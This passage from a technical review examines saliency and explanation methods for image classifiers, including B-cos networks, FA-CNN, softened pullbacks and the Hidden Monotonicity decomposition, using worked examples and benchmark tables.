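With only 150,000 photographs, 1% of the full set, the linear classifier's accuracy stayed within about a point of the original's. On 2 by 2 grids, the aligned network's built-in map scored 81.0%, according to the appendix to *ALign Once to Explain*. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, scored 54.4% on the original network. The main text gives 84.2% for the aligned network, but the reported gain of 26.6 points fits 81.0%. For DINOv3, another of the teachers, the developers now recommend a newer version that estimates depth better, according to Hugging Face's *ALOE* page.

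The built-in map is exact for the copy but explains SigLIP2 only indirectly. The same limitation applies to the networks in which Herdt and colleagues replaced the strided layers.

### FA-CNN: one group of feature maps per class

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, make the feature maps themselves the explanation. In an ordinary convolutional network, the tenth feature map in one layer need not have anything to do with the tenth in the next, because each layer mixes them freely. FA-CNN (Feature-Align CNN) is meant to keep them in order, using what the paper calls a dampened skip connection:

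X_L = ReLU((1 − β)X_{L−1} + β·tanh(F(X_{L−1}))), with β = 1/L

Here X_L holds the feature maps after layer L, and F is the layer's ordinary computation. The tanh function keeps what each layer adds between −1 and 1. As long as the ReLU changes no values and there is no pooling, X_L is the plain average of the tanh outputs up to that layer, so later layers can't outweigh earlier ones. Farvardin and Chapman prove that in a network of N layers, the maps change by at most 1/N per layer once they are rescaled by L/N and pooled to the same size.

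FA-CNN's last layer has R feature maps for each class, about six in the ImageNet experiment, and the class score is the average of all the values in those maps. This gives a short proof that the Grad-CAM map is, apart from a constant factor, the average of the class's own maps. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to the map's values. In FA-CNN this derivative is the same positive constant for all the maps of the class and zero for the others. The maps contain no negative values, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU changes nothing. The network computes the maps for all classes in one forward pass, without any gradients.

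The equality holds for the class score before the network divides the scores by their sum to get its final output. It also means that FA-CNN's maps share Grad-CAM's limitations, in that they are coarse and show only evidence in favour of a class. The theorem about gradual change still allows an early map to differ completely from the last one, because a change of 1/24 per layer adds up to the full range from 0 to 1 over 24 layers. For a photograph of a stork, for example, the early maps highlighted the grass.

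The design did not reduce accuracy in a comparison with the same network without it:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Same network, ordinary connections and classifier | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 94.89% | 77.31% | 83.44% |

On ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, most of the improvement came from averaging each class's own maps, since the new connections alone reached 77.50%. In a pixel-removal test, RISE and another method that covers parts of the image did better than FA-CNN when up to 20% of the pixels were removed. Farvardin and Chapman suggest this is because those methods can also identify evidence against a class.

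### What an exact summary leaves out

Exactness alone is a weak requirement. For any network and any image that is not entirely zero, we could choose the row

W(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖²

A row of W(x) that is just the photograph scaled by the right number satisfies f(x) = W(x)x exactly. The B-cos row is much more informative because it is the product of the weights and gates that the network applies. But it isn't the only informative row that gives the correct output when multiplied by x.

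The unit from the earlier example shows the difference. For the input (0.3, 0.4), weights of (1, 0) and B = 2, the row is (0.6, 0), so the second pixel contributes nothing. The gradient is about (0.98, −0.29), because brightening the second pixel turns the input away from the weights and lowers the cosine. Gradient times input gives 0.295 and −0.115, which also sum to the output of 0.18. Scaling every input value by the same positive factor leaves the cosines unchanged and scales the output by that factor, and for any differentiable function with this property, gradient times input sums to the output. The same holds for a whole network of such units, so it has two different contribution maps that both sum exactly to the output.

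The built-in map and gradient times input make different predictions about changes to the image. If we black out the second pixel, the output rises from 0.18 to 0.30. The built-in map predicts no change, while gradient times input predicts a rise of 0.115. In a ReLU network without constants, the row is the gradient, so it describes infinitesimal changes correctly. A B-cos row isn't guaranteed to, because it leaves out any effect a pixel has by changing a gate. Similarly, in attention, the row shows what a patch contributed but not why the network attended to it. The next section applies similar rows, called pullbacks, to ordinary pretrained networks.

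Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that they optimise their networks to be explainable under this particular backward pass. A readable picture is weak evidence that B-cos networks learn better features, because the design rewards weights that look like their inputs. Maps that reveal something unwelcome are better evidence. Besides the bright image borders, the maps showed units that responded to watermarks, which were much more common in some classes than in others. For gondolas and golf carts, the maps sometimes included the background.

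Tests that change the image give a less clear result. Maser and colleagues removed 16 by 16 blocks of pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest. The class probability fell faster for the aligned B-cos networks than for the original networks with AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients, but LIME did best for SigLIP2. Because this test compares different networks as well as different maps, the aligned networks may simply be more sensitive to missing blocks.

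In a separate study using DINOv3, 41 people chose which of two maps better helped them understand the prediction. A statistical model fitted to their choices put the B-cos map ahead of LIME 85.3% of the time, and LIME came last of the six methods. LIME's best result in the block-removal test was for SigLIP2, not DINOv3, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the method people like least can be good at finding the regions a network depends on.

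## Replacing the gradient with a modified backward pass

Changing only the backward pass of an ordinary pretrained network can produce a picture that looks like the class. In *Pulling back the curtain on ReLU networks*, Satkiewicz (2025) concluded from such pictures that ordinary networks already have features aligned with the images, and that the on-off gates of ReLU units hide these features in the gradient. In 2026, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń extended the method to transformers and compared it with the gradient on several measures. The method leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the picture is no longer their gradient, so it may describe a smoother function instead of the network.

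### Why hard gates could add noise

The argument starts at the border between two linear regions, where the gradient jumps but the logit is continuous. If we treat the constant terms as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, the jump must therefore be at right angles to the image. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the gradient changes from (2, −2) to (3, −1) at the image (0.6, 0.4), and the weight on the extra input changes from 0 to −1. The jump is (1, 1, −1), and its dot product with the image and extra input, (0.6, 0.4, 1), is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. Ordinary training fits the logit, so it does little to control a part of the gradient that leaves the logit unchanged.

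Satkiewicz suspects that much of the noise in the gradient comes from units that are barely on, and that some useful units are missing from it because they are barely off. A ReLU's gate is 1 whether the unit receives 0.01 or 10, so the gradient doesn't reflect how strongly each unit responds.

### The pullback and the gradient

The pullback is the row of the dynamic linear map for a given class. B-cos networks use this row as their explanation. We compute it by recording the gates during the forward pass and treating them as constants during the backward pass. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLU and max pooling, the pullback equals the gradient.

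The two differ when a gate varies smoothly. The activation function SiLU multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The pullback uses sigmoid(z) as its factor, while the derivative is

sigmoid(z) + z · sigmoid(z) · (1 − sigmoid(z))

At z = −2 the pullback factor is 0.119 and the derivative is −0.091, so the two backward passes send signals of opposite sign through the same unit. Both numbers describe the unit correctly. The derivative is the slope at z = −2, where a slight increase in z makes the output more negative. The pullback factor is the average slope between z = −2 and z = 0, over which the output rises from −0.238 to 0.

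In attention, the pullback holds the weights between patches fixed, while the gradient also includes how those weights change with the input. Suppose two patches hold the numbers 1 and 2, and their weights are the softmax of those numbers, 0.27 and 0.73. The pullback gives the first patch a factor of 0.27. The gradient gives it only 0.07, because raising the first number also shifts weight away from the larger second number.

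Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. The pullback treats the standard deviation as a constant. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the pullback factor from the third input to the third output is 0.82, but the derivative is only 0.20 because raising the 3 also increases the standard deviation. Multiplying all three values by the same positive number doesn't change the outputs, so gradient times input sums to zero for each output. Multiplying the inputs by the pullback factors instead gives contributions that sum to the output.

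### Softened gates

For a ReLU network the exact pullback is no cleaner than the gradient, because it is the gradient. Satkiewicz therefore replaces each hard gate in the backward pass with

sigmoid(z/τ)

where z is the signal the unit received and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the switch is. The forward pass still uses ordinary ReLUs. The 2025 paper used τ = 0.3 for every unit and called the result an excitation pullback. Later versions call it a semantic pullback.

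We can also read the soft gate as the expected value of a hard gate under local noise. If we add noise ε to z, drawn from a bell-shaped logistic distribution with scale τ, the probability that the unit is on is

P(z + ε > 0) = sigmoid(z/τ)

At τ = 0.3, a unit that receives 0.1 is on 58% of the time, and one that receives −0.1 is on 42%. If the noise is independent for each unit, the softened pullback is the average of the maps from all the noisy gate patterns. This is similar to SmoothGrad, but the noise is at the gates instead of the pixels.

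Depth makes the effect much stronger. A path through ten units that each receive 1 keeps 70% of its weight, while a path through ten units that each receive 0.05 keeps only 0.2%. With hard gates, both paths would keep their full weight. The softened pullback also changes gradually near a border. In the two-pixel network with the first pixel at 0.6, it moves only from (1.83, −0.84) to (1.81, −0.80) as the second pixel rises from 0.39 to 0.41.

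The 2025 method also softens max pooling, using the gradient of a softmax-weighted average. For the tile from the section on pooling, with values 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, about 65% of the signal goes to the 0.6, 36% to the 0.5, and almost none to the other two positions. This should reduce the grain that pooling adds to the gradient.

### Double pullback and pullback ascent

On transformers, a single pullback often seemed to mark the background. An intermediate version of the paper therefore introduced the double pullback, which moves the image a step along the first pullback and computes a second pullback at the new image. The proposed explanation is that the first step mainly shifts the attention weights, and the second pullback can then show the object.

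Pullback ascent repeats this, by default for five steps of length 20, and displays the total change to the image. In the 2025 paper, pixel values ranged from −1 to 1 and the total change was limited to a length of 100. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that limit would be 50, somewhat more than the 40 that Kaur and colleagues used with robust networks. On a ResNet50, five steps were enough to add recognisable parts of a chosen class. In one photograph, a boy's nose turned into a church steeple. The same procedure with ordinary gradients produced barely discernible features.

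The clearest pictures came from an older set of trained ResNet50 weights. Satkiewicz found it harder to get similar quality from a newer set, at least with one temperature for all units, and suspects that heavier regularisation changed the signals the units receive.

### Measuring infidelity

The November 2026 version tests a ResNet50, a VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer that gradually reduces its resolution. One of its measures is infidelity, which compares the change in the logit that a map predicts with the actual change:

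infidelity = E[ (δ · v − (S(x) − S(x − δ)))² ]

where v is the map, δ is a random change to the image and E is the average over such changes. Lower is better. These are the means for 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Network | Gradient | Softened pullback | Gradient ascent | Pullback ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| PVT | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| VGG11 | 100.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

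Pullback ascent cut mean infidelity by factors of 2.8 to 5.5 compared with gradient ascent. Part of its advantage over a single gradient comes from taking several steps, since gradient ascent also did much better. On PVT, gradient ascent even did better than a single pullback.

Infidelity depends on the size of a map as well as its pattern. Suppose we black out one of the two pixels in the image (0.6, 0.5), chosen with equal probability. The gradient has an infidelity of 1.2 and the softened pullback 0.47. But both units receive 0.1 at this image, so the pullback is the gradient multiplied by 0.58, and the two maps would look identical when displayed. A map of zeros does even better, with an infidelity of 0.45.

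Scale probably also explains why the infidelity scores changed so much between versions of the paper. In the intermediate version, pullback ascent had an infidelity of about 604,000 on PVT, compared with 49 for the gradient. In the November version, which uses different images, pullback ascent had 1.6 and the gradient had 8.9. The ascent map is a change to the image rather than a slope of the logit, so its raw size is arbitrary. The later comparison presumably rescales it.

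### Sixty comparisons

The November version compares each pullback method with its gradient counterpart. The four pairs are single maps, ascent, averages over noisy images, and averages over both noisy images and noisy weights. With three networks and five measures, this gives 60 comparisons. The pullback was better in 46, worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. These counts use 95% confidence intervals without a correction for multiple comparisons.

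The pullback scored better in all 12 comparisons of infidelity and all 12 of Focus, a localisation test much like the grid pointing game. The single pullback raised Focus from 0.63 to 0.75 on ResNet50, from 0.54 to 0.61 on VGG11 and from 0.56 to 0.62 on PVT. Its maps also changed less under small changes to the image in 11 of 12 comparisons, though stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

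The two remaining measures are correlations, so the overall scale of the map's values doesn't affect them. Faithfulness correlation tests whether the score falls more when the map's values at the altered pixels have a larger sum. The single pullback raised it from 0.24 to 0.39 on ResNet50 and from 0.46 to 0.61 on VGG11. These gains are stronger evidence that softening improves the map's pattern than the infidelity figures are.

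But most of this advantage disappeared when both maps were averaged over noise. In the 12 comparisons of averaged maps on the two correlation measures, the pullback was clearly better in one and worse in five. Softening the gates and averaging the gradient evidently remove much of the same variation. A single softened pullback is much faster than SmoothGrad, though. For ten images on ResNet50, it took 0.097 seconds, compared with 2.6 for SmoothGrad and 0.064 for the gradient.

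The results also depend on the settings, and a smoother map does not always predict the score best. On ResNet50, a single pullback had an infidelity of 25.5 with the 2025 paper's temperature of 0.3 and 6.0 with the new default. On VGG11, making the backward pass through max pooling almost hard again lowered infidelity from 16.3 to 9.1, but it made the maps much less stable and slightly worse at locating the class.

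PVT's improvement seems to come mainly from leaving terms out of the derivative. Its default temperatures are 1, which leaves the attention weights, and apparently the activation gates, as they were in the forward pass. On ResNet50 and VGG11, the improvement comes entirely from softening, because without it the pullback would be the gradient.

### The path hypothesis and the debate on LessWrong

The 2025 paper relied on pictures and a theory. Its path stability hypothesis is that the paths through a network's units that matter for each image are settled early in training and largely determine the network's later decisions. The network would then behave like a kernel machine, which is a linear model applied to images transformed by a fixed function. If so, the softened pullback would approximate the direction of the kernel machine's gradient and be more faithful to the network's decisions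 than the ordinary gradient. Satkiewicz expected the hypothesis to hold only partly and called the formal work "preliminary and partly speculative".

*It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable* (Satkiewicz, 2025) presented the work in August 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety. One reader objected that the main figure was weaker evidence than it seemed, because striking saliency maps had misled researchers before. Satkiewicz replied that the purpose of the theory was to argue that the maps are faithful. He also pointed out that five plain steps, without the usual constraints to keep images natural, produced features specific to both the image and the class, and that these were arguably the features a person would pick out.

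The reply answers only part of the objection. An edge detector can't produce different features for different classes, so class-specific pictures rule out the simplest illusion, in which the method only detects edges. But earlier maps were misleading precisely because they matched what a person would pick out, and the theory depends on a hypothesis that the paper had not tested.

Another reader remarked that ReLU networks are only locally linear and that their nonlinearity is much of what makes them interesting. The author replied that the claim was about linearity after the fixed transformation, not in the pixels. Later versions of the paper put more weight on measurements. The intermediate version moved the idea of early, stable paths to an appendix and left a systematic investigation to future work.

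### Splitting a network into two monotone parts

*Hidden Monotonicity* also leaves the predictions unchanged, but rewrites the network before reading its gradients. It expresses a ReLU network as a difference, f = g − h, in which both parts are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output, and convex, meaning that they curve only upwards. The method splits every weight into a positive and a negative part and uses the identity

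ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

The two-pixel network becomes

g = 2·max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₁ + x₂, 1) and h = 2x₂ + 1

At (0.6, 0.5), g is 2.3 and h is 2, so g − h gives the correct logit, 0.3. Their gradients are (3, 1) and (0, 2), and the difference between them is the ordinary gradient, (3, −1). For the second pixel, the split keeps the 1 from g separate from the 2 from h, which partly cancel to −1 in the ordinary gradient.

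Nothing cancels within either part, so the values become very large in a deep network. To limit this growth, the method subtracts α times a term built from the absolute weights. At α = 0.5 the result is a multiple of the original gradient, and at α = 0 it resembles the gradients of the two parts. Most of the reported maps use α = 0.4. SplitGrad displays these shifted gradients, while SplitCAM multiplies them by the activity in a hidden layer. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies ordinary gradients by hidden-layer activity in the same way.

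The table shows some of the results for VGG16 on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Pointing is how often the highest value lies on the object. Pixel flipping is similar to the deletion test, but a higher score is better.

| Map | Pointing | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 0.938 | 1.590 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.836 | 2.404 |
| SplitGrad, layer 12 | 0.883 | 1.756 |
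| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Guided backpropagation, layer 2 | 0.883 | 2.302 |
| Random | 0.458 | 1.585 |

*Hidden Monotonicity* reports improvements in faithfulness, robustness and localisation, but no single map achieved all of them. The SplitCAM map that was best at pointing did no better than a random map on pixel flipping. That comparison is a little unfair, because random maps are scattered, which helps them on such tests. But LayerCAM beat every split method on pixel flipping.

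A more basic problem with reading g and h separately is that the gradient of each part depends on the chosen split as well as on the classifier. In the two-pixel network, we can add 5x₁ to both parts without changing the logit, and both stay monotone and convex. But the gradient of g at (0.6, 0.5) changes from (3, 1) to (8, 1). We have the same kind of freedom when we add a common term to every logit.

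The gradients of g and h also come from multiplying matrices without negative entries. Such products lose information about the class under the conditions of Sixt and colleagues' theorem, so comparing the split methods' maps for different classes would be a particularly useful test.

*Hidden Monotonicity* also trains small MNIST networks as differences of this kind from the start, with the inverted image as the input to h. The gradient of g highlights strokes that are present, and the gradient of h highlights strokes that are missing. Here g and h together are the trained model, so their gradients describe it directly.

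### The network's features or a smoother substitute's

For a network with one hidden layer, the softened pullback is exactly the gradient of a different network, with Softplus units (β = 1/τ) in place of ReLUs. In deeper networks the match is only approximate, because the forward pass still uses ReLUs. In both cases the map has an explanation gap, and its clarity alone can't show that the original network is less noisy than its gradient suggests.

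A smoother substitute can still contain real information about the original. At (0.6, 0.3), the second unit in the two-pixel network is slightly off, and ascent along the gradient never switches it on. The softened pullback there is (1.88, −1.04), so each step along it raises the sum of the pixels, and the unit soon switches on. The pullback therefore reflects a response that the original network has at a nearby point. This supports a modest version of the claim, that soft gates reveal features the network would use for nearby images.

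The pullback also has the advantage of depending on the class. The intermediate version compared VGG11 maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. The mean correlation was −0.05 for the softened pullback and −0.04 for the gradient, but 0.43 for a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and 0.998 for deconvolution, a method closely related to guided backpropagation. The correlations for the pullback varied a lot between images, but it clearly doesn't produce the same map for every class.

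The November version doesn't include a test with randomised weights. A clear picture of the object from random weights would be strong evidence against the method. There is reason to expect the pullback to pass such a test, because softened gates keep the negative signals that guided backpropagation discards. In the earlier example of four units at different angles to the image, units with equal activity carry opposite signals, so the softened map stays at right angles to the image, as the plain gradient does.

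Satkiewicz also points out that different networks give similar features at similar places, which suggests that they have learned similar things. This is plausible because they were all trained on ImageNet, but applying the same smoothing to each of them could also make their maps more alike. One could tell these explanations apart by softening the gates of networks known to rely on different cues, such as the object in one and the background in another.

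The most direct check is to classify with the softened gates. Multiplying the softened pullback by the image and adding the constant terms gives the substitute's score. In the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.3), that score is 0.40, while the true logit is 0.60. Satkiewicz acknowledges that using the pullbacks this way may change a network's prediction. When it does, the picture comes from a function that classifies the image differently from the network.
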